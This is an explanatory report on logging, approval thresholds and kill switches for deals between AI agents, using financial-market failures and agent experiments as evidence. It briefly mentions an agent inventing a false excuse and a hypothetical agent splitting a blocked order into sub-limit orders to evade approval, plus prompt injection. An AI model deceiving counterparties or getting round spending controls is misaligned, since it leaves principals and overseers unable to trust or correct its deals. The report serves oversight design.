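# Recording and approving deals between AI agents: audit trails, human approval thresholds and their costs

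## What is an agent-to-agent transaction, and what would it mean to record or stop one?

An agent-to-agent transaction is a purchase, sale or other exchange in which software acts for both sides. The buyer's software looks for a supplier, negotiates terms and places the order. The seller's software quotes a price, agrees to or refuses changes, and accepts the order. People set the aims beforehand and bear the consequences, but no one needs to be watching when the programs agree on a price. Recording such a deal means keeping enough evidence for someone to reconstruct it later. Stopping one means letting a human refuse it before it takes effect, or halt or reverse it afterwards.

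### Agents, principals and mandates

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to plan and take actions, such as ordering or paying, with some independence. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe a loop in which the model plans a step towards its task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new text. The harness matters for control because it can hold a proposed action until a person approves it. Reid and colleagues point out that words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe what the output looks like and don't imply human-like understanding or intent.

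An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, including its agent. The principal gives the agent a mandate, a recorded authority covering what it may do, up to what amount, with whom and until when. Agents can pass mandates down a chain. If a purchasing agent starts a new agent to handle a payment, the new agent should generally receive only a subset of the purchasing agent's permissions.

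Machines have sold things for a long time. A vending machine needs no shopkeeper, but its prices are fixed and the buyer makes every decision. A fixed trading algorithm buys and sells shares faster than anybody can follow, but it applies rules that its programmers wrote, so an investigator with the code and the market data can in principle rerun it and get the same orders. A language model's decisions are much harder to reproduce. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers and sensitivity to small changes in wording among the known weaknesses of language models, so two nearly identical instructions may lead to different deals, and an investigator will not learn why by reading the code.

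A human buying online has discretion too, but the click is evidence of a decision, and the buyer can explain it afterwards. In *When AI Clicks "Pay"*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin says that traditional payments laws assume a human decision at the time of the transaction. It sorts current systems by how much of that decision the human still makes. In assisted buying, the user approves each payment. A semi-agentic system buys once preset conditions are met, such as a price falling below a limit. An autonomous agent receives only a goal and chooses the transactions itself.

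### Project Deal

The clearest public example of trading with autonomous agents on both sides is a small experiment by the AI company Anthropic. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 Anthropic employees let Claude, the company's language model, trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy and how they wanted to bargain, and the answers became the instructions for that person's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary English on the office messaging system, without going back to the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

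Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned some participants a weaker model. On average, the stronger model sold a given item for $2.68 more and bought one for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one pair of runs, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model was selling and $38 when the weaker one was. Participants still rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Anthropic could detect the disadvantage only because it had several complete sets of deals to compare, which a participant in a real market would not have.

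The participants were colleagues who volunteered and had little money at stake, so the experiment shows that agents can close such deals but provides little evidence of how they would behave in deals between competing firms. According to a footnote, running agents without human sign-off does not reflect how Anthropic thinks people should deploy them.

### A £50,000 order, stage by stage

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent agrees to buy 10,000 sensors from a supplier's sales agent at £5 each, and a third agent, working for the manufacturer's finance department, pays the £50,000. Nobody has planned for a dispute, so the only evidence afterwards is whatever the systems involved happened to record.

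A transaction begins with an *instruction*. A production manager types that the plant needs 10,000 of the usual sensors by the end of the month, at about £5. The agent must decide whether £5.40 is "about £5" and which of two similar parts is "the usual". The chat system may keep the message, but there is no record of the limits the manager had in mind and never typed. In Project Deal, the interviews took less than ten minutes, and one employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

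During the *search* the agent reads catalogues and supplier websites. It may never reach the best offer, because some sites block agents. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) reports that retailers' bot blockers stopped some purchases when Reuters had Muse, Meta's personal agent, buy presents for an invented family in November 2026. A hostile page may also contain text that the model treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The suppliers' web servers will probably log each visit, but not why the agent passed over a cheaper supplier. By the time anyone asks, the prices on the pages may have changed.

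*Negotiation* produces a lot of text, some of it possibly false. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for a slow reply and claimed it had been busy moving into a new place. A sales agent that invents a delivery date does more damage. Both firms may have copies of the messages, or the software may have discarded them when the session ended. If the copies differ, neither firm can prove that its own is the original.

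The next stage is *commitment*, when one agent accepts and the other confirms. If the confirmation arrives late, the purchasing agent may send the order again, and the supplier's system then books 20,000 sensors instead of 10,000. The evidence is better at this stage because the purchase order and confirmation are held in two accounting systems. These records establish the quantity and price, but not whether the agent had authority to spend £50,000.

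*Payment* can go out twice, or go to a fraudster who has altered the bank details on the invoice. The bank will have a reliable record of the amount, the time and the receiving account. It will also know that someone used the manufacturer's credentials, but perhaps not that it was an agent, or who instructed it. At *delivery*, a carrier collects a signature and the warehouse counts boxes. This provides independent evidence of what arrived, but perhaps not of the specification the agents agreed.

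Suppose the sensors turn out to be the wrong model, and a *dispute* follows. The manager denies authorising that part, while the supplier produces an acceptance from the manufacturer's own agent. Sheppard Mullin expects similar consumer disputes, in which an agent misunderstands a preference and buys something more expensive, the customer calls the charge unauthorised, and the bank and the merchant consider it valid. Asking the purchasing agent for its reasons helps little, because unless the software saved the session, the agent has no record to draw on and may still generate a plausible explanation.

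The evidence that happens to exist is strongest for payments and deliveries, because banks and carriers keep records for their own purposes. It is weakest for the instruction, the search and the negotiation, where the agent used its discretion and where this dispute began.

### Logs and audit trails, approvals and overrides

Almost every system involved in the sensor order writes a log, which is any record a system makes of its own events. Engineers keep logs mostly to find faults. They choose what to record, may delete it after a few weeks, and can often edit it. An audit trail is a set of linked records complete and trustworthy enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened and who was responsible. The purchasing agent's log may record an order leaving at 14:02, and the supplier's log an order arriving at 14:04. Even if both entries are accurate, they don't form an audit trail, because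 nothing links them to each other, to the manager's instruction or to the payment, and an outsider must trust each firm that nobody changed them. Records are tamper-evident if later changes can be detected, even if nothing prevents them.

There are also several ways to stop a deal. Under an approval rule, the purchasing agent prepares the £50,000 order and a human must agree before the agent sends it. The approval threshold is the condition that triggers this requirement, such as an amount or a new supplier. Escalation is passing the proposed order to the human. In an override, a human stops, changes or reverses an action during or after execution. A kill switch is a broad override that immediately halts one agent, or all of a firm's agents, and cancels their open transactions.

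An override becomes less effective as the order proceeds. While the agents are still bargaining, the manager can call off the purchase at no cost. After commitment, cancelling may require the supplier's consent or a fee, and after payment the manufacturer has to ask for its money back. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. They put logging in a separate class of foundational controls, on which the others depend.

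The sensor order illustrates that dependence. Suppose the manager clicks "approve", and two months later the supplier claims the price excluded delivery. Without a record of what was on the screen, the approval proves only that somebody clicked. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a live booking that addressed this problem by combining the two controls. The customer approved a specific flight and fare, and Mastercard's record system, Verifiable Intent, linked that approval to the transaction. A payment that did not match the approval would not have gone through.

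A record alone, by contrast, does not prevent a loss. The manufacturer could have a perfect record of £50,000 going to a fraudster and still have lost the money. The record might help it recover the money or show who should bear the loss, but someone would still have to bear it. When Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, asked who would be responsible for an agent's wrong purchase, Mastercard pointed to Verifiable Intent but did not specify who would ultimately be liable.

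### How much agents buy in late 2026

Most consumers use AI to find products and track deals but still press "buy" themselves, the analyst Andrew Lipsman told Marketplace for *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). Only 8 percent of US shoppers use agents for purchases, according to a Salesforce report that Reuters cited alongside its test of Muse.

Much larger figures circulate, but they measure different things. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports Salesforce's forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week to 30 November 2026, 21 percent of the total, and notes that the estimate rests partly on market assumptions. Influenced sales include those where a shopper reads a recommendation and buys unaided. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91 percent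 rise in visits to shops from AI tools.

Figures for orders that agents actually placed are tiny by comparison. Consumers spent about $20 million through agents using Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to New York Times reporting relayed in ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026). That is about 0.05 percent of the $40 billion Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. Link carries only part of Stripe's agent traffic, but a wider estimate is also small. The consultancy Bain, cited in iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026), put agents at 0.4 percent of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2 percent of their value.

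Growth from this low base is very fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many agent-placed orders on the fraud-prevention company's network over those days as in the 2025 peak season, but gives no absolute number. Even these orders often involve a person. Muse placed 53 percent of them in the last week of November, and in the Reuters test it asked for approval before completing purchases. In September 2026, Mastercard introduced a virtual card that lets an agent buy without asking for approval each time. In a survey that Sataua cites, 7 percent of fashion shoppers in Britain and the United States said they would allow purchases without approval under conditions set in advance.

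Hardly any of this is agent-to-agent in the full sense. Forter found that 80 percent of agent orders went through a shop's ordinary web pages, with the agent filling in the forms, and the rest through a checkout built for agents. Neither route requires the seller to have an agent or to negotiate. Software does pay software directly, but in very small amounts. The data firm Allium, cited in Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*, counted 68.3 million agent payments over blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in total, or about five cents each on average.

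Evidence of agent-to-agent transactions between businesses comes mainly from pilots and demonstrations. In a Mastercard demonstration described in etailment's *Mastercard* (2026), an agent preparing an advertising campaign made nine payments to two suppliers within a budget approved once at the start. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that systems of deliberately connected agents were rare even inside one organisation, and that agents dealing with outside parties mostly had narrow tasks and strict limits.

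The closest live example to the sensor order covers only the payment stage. The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* describes agents that pay invoices through suppliers' own payment portals, with each payment tied to a particular invoice. The buyer approves each invoice before the agent pays it, so the agent has no price to negotiate.

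## What have automated financial markets already taught about records and stops?

Software has traded with software on share and futures exchanges for decades, and regulators have written detailed rules for recording and stopping those trades. They wrote much of this rulebook in response to two American failures, the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the breakdown of the broker Knight Capital's order system on 1 August 2012. Regulators investigated both at length, so there is good evidence on which records and stops worked.

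### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. Two regulators investigated. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The fall began in a future called the E-Mini, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

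According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), prices were already dropping over worries about European debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It completed the sale in 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, when the company entered some of the orders by hand, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

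High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. At 2:41 they began aggressively reselling them. This raised trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of the morning's level. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME, described a final drop of 12.75 points in about half a second. At 2:45:28 CME's software halted E-Mini trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then rose.

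Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically because prices had moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or a disaster they had not heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so their staff could follow only some of the securities. With so many buyers gone, orders to sell at any price were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post only to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00 p.m. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price.

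The fund's program worked as set, and a person had chosen both the sale and the settings. An approval step would therefore have changed little unless the approver had considered how other firms' software would respond. The automatic pauses made sense for each firm, but together they removed the buyers the market needed.

### Why reconstruction took months

The regulators published a preliminary report on 18 May and the final one on 30 September, almost five months after the crash of 6 May 2010. In the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), staff could not yet completely rule out a typing error, hacking or terrorism. They explained that trades took microseconds, while the collection of trading data was neither standardised nor fully automated. There was also a lot of data to analyse. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) quotes the SEC as having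 analysed over 19 billion executed shares and the best prices for more than 7,800 securities on each exchange in each millisecond of the day.

Poor links between the records made this harder. Each exchange that kept an audit trail used its own format and contents. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) reports that staff could not practically follow an order once brokers had passed it on, split it or combined it with others. The records often didn't identify the customer, or even show that two sets of orders came from the same customer. A separate system for requesting data from brokers covered completed trades but not orders, and omitted the time of each trade.

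On 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, the SEC proposed Rule 613, which would require the exchanges and FINRA to build a single Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT. The SEC also had motives beyond the crash. When it adopted the rule in 2012, it said the CAT would help investigate insider trading and market manipulation, as well as reconstruct market-wide events.

### How the CAT follows an order

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a central database to which exchanges and brokers report whenever an order is received, passed to another firm, changed, cancelled or executed. A report includes the time, the security, the price and quantity, the firm handling the order and a code for the customer.

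The SEC first wanted every order to carry one identifier from start to finish and firms to report in real time. It dropped both requirements after objections about cost. Firms may use their own identifiers, provided the database can later link each order's records, and they have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report. The SEC had based its early estimate of about $4 billion to create the system on building it from scratch with real-time collection, but acknowledged in 2012 that those assumptions might no longer hold.

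If a customer asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares, A records the order under its own number and sends it to broker B with a routing label. B gives the order a new number and reports it along with A's label, then sends 600 shares to one exchange and 400 to another, each with a new label. The database uses the labels to match A's report of sending the order with B's report of receiving it, then does the same for B and the exchanges, building a chain from the customer to both trades. Neither broker needs to know the other's numbering, but a missing or mistyped label breaks the chain. Partly for that reason, it takes time to finish linking the records. Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025) gives the deadline as 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day after the trade.

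### Cost, privacy and control

The SEC approved the exchanges' plan for the CAT on 15 November 2016 (SEC, 2026), but brokers did not start reporting until 2020, ten years after the crash. At approval, the SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. By 2025 it cost over $248 million, an increase that Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* attributes to growth in trading volumes and message traffic. Cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

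Some of the savings came from keeping less data. In 2025 the SEC cut the period for which the CAT must hold data from six years to five. In March 2026 it let the operators delete everything older than three years and stop producing preliminary links between order records unless a regulator asks for them (SEC, 2026). An investigator who opens a case four years after a trade can no longer count on finding it in the CAT.

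The dispute over personal data lasted longer. In *Victory for liberty*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that supported a lawsuit over the CAT's funding, calls the system one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in finance. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, says in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that it also pressed the SEC for years about privacy and data risks. By April 2026 the SEC (2026) had permanently ended the reporting of personally identifiable information. Regulators can still use anonymised customer codes to see that two orders came from one customer, which they often could not do in 2010, but they have to ask the broker for the customer's name.

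Brokers and exchanges also fought over who should pay. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that on 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding arrangement but left the database running. The court found it unreasonable that the exchanges could pass all their CAT costs to brokers while keeping control of the system, according to National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025). In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement. For each trade, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker pay equal shares, as *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. Opponents went back to the same court, which by May was considering whether to block the new fees before ruling on their legality, according to SIFMA's *ASA and Citadel Securities v. SEC* (2026).

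On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 613, take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would still report much the same information. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the current structure has 29 owners, and that brokers and their customers would probably still bear the cost through other fees. In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* did not expect a change before late 2027. The existing duties apply in the meantime. Despite their complaints, the exchanges had told the SEC in June that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*).

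### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The facts come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

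At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders to exchanges for customer orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

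Senior staff at Knight saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. While the router was still trading, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

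The SEC concluded, in hindsight, that a second check of the installation or proper monitoring of the emails could have prevented the disaster. Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault but did not review its controls more broadly. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the agency's first action under its market access rule.

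### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and makes brokers responsible for automated checks on orders before they reach the market. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and apparent duplicates. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. People set the limits in advance and the software blocks orders that exceed them, so no human approves individual orders.

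The limit on the total matters most in a case like Knight's. Knight traded 397 million shares in 4 million trades, or about 100 shares a trade, so a cap on the size of single orders would probably have caught nothing. A cap on the firm's total exposure, connected to the router, would have stopped the orders. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control at the point where orders left the router. Software there could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones.

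The European Union's counterpart is RTS 6, a technical standard under its financial markets law, MiFID II, that took effect in January 2018. RTS 6 requires limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages. It also requires a throttle on repetition, which switches the system off after a set number of automated executions until a designated person switches it on again. To address the problem of unread emails, it requires alerts from real-time monitoring to arrive within five seconds of the event.

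RTS 6 also requires a kill switch ("kill functionality"). A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. To do this, it must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without a record of this, a firm with a faulty algorithm has to cancel everything or guess which orders came from it.

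A kill switch does not undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after five minutes, it would still have owned whatever it had bought by then. Someone also has to decide to use the switch, and nobody at Knight had instructions for that decision.

### Do circuit breakers calm markets?

Unlike a kill switch, which halts one firm, a circuit breaker halts trading for everybody. CME's five-second pause in 2010 was a circuit breaker. It guards against a cascade of stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell once the price falls to a level the trader has chosen. Those sales can push the price down to the next trader's level. The exchange's software pauses trading if the waiting orders would move the E-Mini outside a set range, which was six points in either direction in 2010.

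After the crash the SEC introduced a circuit breaker for individual shares, which paused trading in a share across US markets for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five minutes. Its replacement, limit up-limit down, blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading in a share if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Trading in all US shares generally halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close, and ends for the day if it falls 20 percent.

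Supporters argue that a pause gives people time to check their data and buyers time to return. The E-Mini's recovery after its five-second pause fits that argument, but prices might have recovered anyway. In March 2020, the market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though its members had helped to run the system they were judging.

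Other studies are less favourable to trading halts. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, compared trading after halts in individual shares with trading after similar price moves that led to no halt. Both volume and volatility were higher after the halts. But exchanges tend to halt a share when there is important news, and it is difficult to remove the effect of the news completely from the comparison.

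A breaker may also bring on the fall it is meant to interrupt, because traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck. This is known as the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a breaker can increase volatility and make prices more likely to reach its trigger. Data from real markets are mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange rose faster as they neared the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit, where panic selling would appear.

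In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after the index fell 5 percent and ended trading for the day after it fell 7 percent. On 7 January, the scheme's fourth day, the index reached the second limit minutes after the first halt ended, and trading was over before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the scheme that night. The two triggers were so close together that traders had good reason to rush to sell before the second, so the episode is stronger evidence against that design than against circuit breakers in general.

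A halt that covers only part of a market creates a further problem. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving sharply, while other exchanges carried on. Some observers told the regulators that orders had gone elsewhere and pushed prices down further. Others believed the slowdown had attracted buyers. The CFTC and SEC's preliminary report did not settle the dispute.

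### Clocks and the order of events

On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data was also delayed. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) reports that for more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities went out 5 to 20 seconds late, or more. Anyone who sorted quotes and trades by arrival time would have put some in the wrong order.

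A computer inside one exchange can number events as they happen, but investigators comparing records across firms usually depend on timestamps, which are only as accurate as the clocks that produce them. Another MiFID II standard, RTS 25, therefore limited how far a clock could differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international reference. The limit was 100 microseconds (a ten-thousandth of a second) for firms using high-frequency trading techniques, one millisecond for most other automated trading, and one second for trading by voice. Firms also had to show how their timestamps traced back to UTC.

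Either firm's clock may be ahead or behind, so timestamps from two firms prove which event came first only if they differ by more than twice the permitted error. That is 200 microseconds if the permitted error is 100 microseconds, and two seconds if it is one second. During the worst of the flash crash, high-frequency traders traded almost 4,000 contracts in two seconds.

The sensor order from the previous section can raise the same problem at a slower pace. Suppose the supplier's agent withdraws its £5 offer at 14:02:10 by its own clock, and the purchasing agent accepts at 14:02:08 by its clock. The acceptance seems to have come first, but if the supplier's clock was three seconds fast, the withdrawal did, and the two firms may disagree about whether they have a contract. Agents that take seconds to write an offer do not need clocks accurate to the microsecond, and ordinary computers can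 keep time to a fraction of a second over the internet. But somebody has to require firms to keep their clocks accurate, and each firm needs evidence that its clock was right on the day of the deal.

RTS 24, which set out the order records that exchanges must keep, included a field for a code identifying the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the trading firm. A similar field on the sensor order would show that the purchasing agent chose the supplier, and which version of the agent it was.

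### What carries over to AI agents

A firm can adopt some of these controls without the other party's cooperation. The manufacturer could limit its purchasing agent to £60,000 a month and have the ordering system enforce the limit, so that the agent cannot override it. If the agent sent the £50,000 order twice, the system would refuse the second one. The manufacturer could also check for duplicates, cap the number of orders the agent places in an hour, and keep a switch that cancels all the agent's open offers.

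Price limits transfer less well to deals between AI agents. Every E-Mini contract with the same expiry date is identical, so software can compare each order with a recent price. The sensors come with a specification, a delivery date and payment terms, and that combination may have no market price. The manufacturer can compare the quote with what it paid last time, which helps with a routine purchase but hardly at all with a new part.

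Measures that need both parties to cooperate are harder still. An exchange admits only approved members and can fine or expel them, and the SEC can order every broker to report matching labels to one database. But a purchasing agent on the open web may deal with a seller it has never met, in another country, whose software keeps no usable log. No common authority can make the two firms label their messages the same way or synchronize their clocks.

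The exchanges were also able to cancel 20,000 trades after the close on 6 May because their members had accepted rules on clearly erroneous trades. The manufacturer would have to ask the supplier to cancel a deal, or go to court. Halting all agents that sell sensors would require someone able to impose the halt on every website and platform at once. Otherwise, buyers' agents could take their orders to the sellers that stayed open, as traders may have done when New York slowed down.

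The CAT took a decade to begin receiving brokers' reports and cost several times its estimate, even with licensed firms, standard products and a regulator that could compel those firms to comply. It also records less than people would need to settle a dispute over an agent's purchase. A CAT-style record of the sensor order would show who offered what, to whom and when, but not that the production manager had asked for "about £5" and "the usual" part.

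## What must a record contain for a deal to be reconstructed later?

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that an audit trail of the sensor order would have to meet. The paper starts from the finding an auditor wants to reach, which covers the action, its context, whether it complied with a given rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. An auditor who lacks evidence for any of these cannot defend the finding.

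### The five conditions

*Action recoverability* means that the record has an entry for every action that matters, with enough detail to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues measure coverage and detail separately. Suppose the purchasing agent took 20 actions that matter and its log has an entry for each. Every entry gives the time and the name of the tool but omits the part, the quantity and the price. Coverage is 100 percent, but detail is only 40 percent, because the log keeps two of the five details an auditor needs.

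*Lifecycle coverage* concerns the steps around an action, such as retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Suppose the ordering system blocks the £50,000 order because nobody has approved it, and the agent then sends three smaller orders that each fall below the limit. A log of completed actions would show three ordinary purchases, and a reader would need the entry for the blocked attempt to suspect that the agent had got round the rule.

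*Policy checkability* means that someone can mechanically apply a rule to the record to find out whether the action complied, broke the rule, or can't be judged from the record. This works only for rules that software can evaluate, such as a spending limit. Whether £5.40 is "about £5" is a matter of judgement, although a record of the manager's exact words would at least give a court something to interpret.

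*Responsibility attribution* requires a record of the whole chain from the component that carried out an action back to the person it acted for. For the payment, the chain runs from the payment tool to the finance agent, then to the purchasing agent and the production manager. If the log contains only the finance agent's call to the bank, an auditor can tell who paid but not who asked for the payment.

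*Evidence integrity* means that any tampering with the record can be detected. The other conditions depend on it, since even a complete record proves little if the manufacturer could have rewritten it unnoticed. Integrity is also hard to add afterwards. If a firm first signs its log digitally in March, it can show that the log hasn't changed since then, but it can't rule out changes made in February.

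Nian and colleagues argue informally that an audit needs all five conditions and no others. They don't say how high a system must score on each. A manufacturer could record 95 percent of actions and still miss the one in dispute.

### One missing field

According to a short proposition in the same paper, an auditor can decide whether an action complied with a rule only if the relevant log entries together preserve every field needed to check that rule. If one of those fields is missing from every relevant entry, the auditor cannot decide, however many events the system has logged.

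Suppose the manufacturer requires a manager to approve orders above £20,000 before the agent sends them. To check whether the agent followed this rule, an auditor needs the amount, the approver, the time of the approval and the time the order was sent. The log may include every page the agent read, every message it exchanged with the supplier, and an order for £50,000 sent at 14:02. But if the software has no field for the approver, the auditor can't tell whether the agent broke the rule. Adding the field later will only help with future orders.

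Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule. The definition is slightly too strict, because an order for £300 complies with the £20,000 rule whoever approved it. But the practical advice is sound. A firm should write its rules first, list the fields needed to check each one, and make sure the software records those fields before the agent starts buying.

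A blank field can also be ambiguous. If the approver's name is missing, nobody may have approved the order, or the software may have failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit entries for the start and end of each phase may help, but they treat the problem as open. The manufacturer could also have its ordering system write "no approval requested" when that is the case, so that a blank would always indicate a fault.

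### The fields needed for the sensor order

According to Nian and colleagues, current agent systems often keep weak records, or none, of errors, retries, approvals and handovers between agents. For the sensor order, the five conditions correspond to the following fields.

| Stage | Fields the record needs | What ordinary logs usually omit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The manager's identity and exact words; the mandate in force, with its limits and expiry date; the versions of the agent and the model | The mandate and the model version |
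| Search | Pages and catalogues the agent read, with copies and times; sites that blocked it; suppliers it passed over | Copies of the pages; suppliers passed over |
| Negotiation | Every offer and reply in full, with sender and time, including refused and withdrawn offers | Refused and withdrawn offers |
| Checks and approval | Each rule applied, the values compared and the result; blocked attempts; who decided, when, what they decided and what they saw | Blocked attempts; what the approver saw; often the approver's identity |
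| Commitment | Final terms as both sides confirmed them; one order number; every retry | Retries; the link between the order and its approval |
| Payment | The purchasing agent's request to the finance agent; the payee's account; the amount; the bank's result; the order number | The request from one agent to the other |
| Delivery | The part number and quantity received; the carrier's signature; a link to the agreed specification | The link to the specification |

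The record must contain the version of the mandate that applied when the agent placed the order. If the manufacturer raised the agent's limit from £40,000 to £60,000 the following week, a record with only the current limit would make an unauthorised order between those amounts look authorised.

The record must list the agent's version and the model's version separately because either can change without the other. The manufacturer might edit the agent's standing instructions while the model stays the same, or the model's provider might update the model while the agent keeps its name. Even with both versions, an investigator could not reliably regenerate the negotiation, so the record must also include the messages.

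The record should include refused offers, because they help reviewers judge the agent's choice. If the supplier offered the sensors at £4.80 with delivery a week later, the agent may have been right to refuse because the plant needed them by the end of the month. If the record omits that offer, nobody can tell whether the agent considered a cheaper deal. Each retry of an order should carry the original order number so that the supplier doesn't book it twice.

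The approval entry must record what the manager's screen showed as well as the click. If the screen showed "10,000 sensors, £50,000" without a part number, the manager approved a quantity and a price but not a particular model. The software should save the screen's content at the time of approval, because a later version may lay out the same order differently or add the missing part number.

### What current systems record

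Nian and colleagues offer three sets of evidence, all from tools they built. The first comes from Agent Audit, a program that checks an agent's source code for security weaknesses without running it. They report that, across six prominent open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, it produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept text from the language model without checking it.

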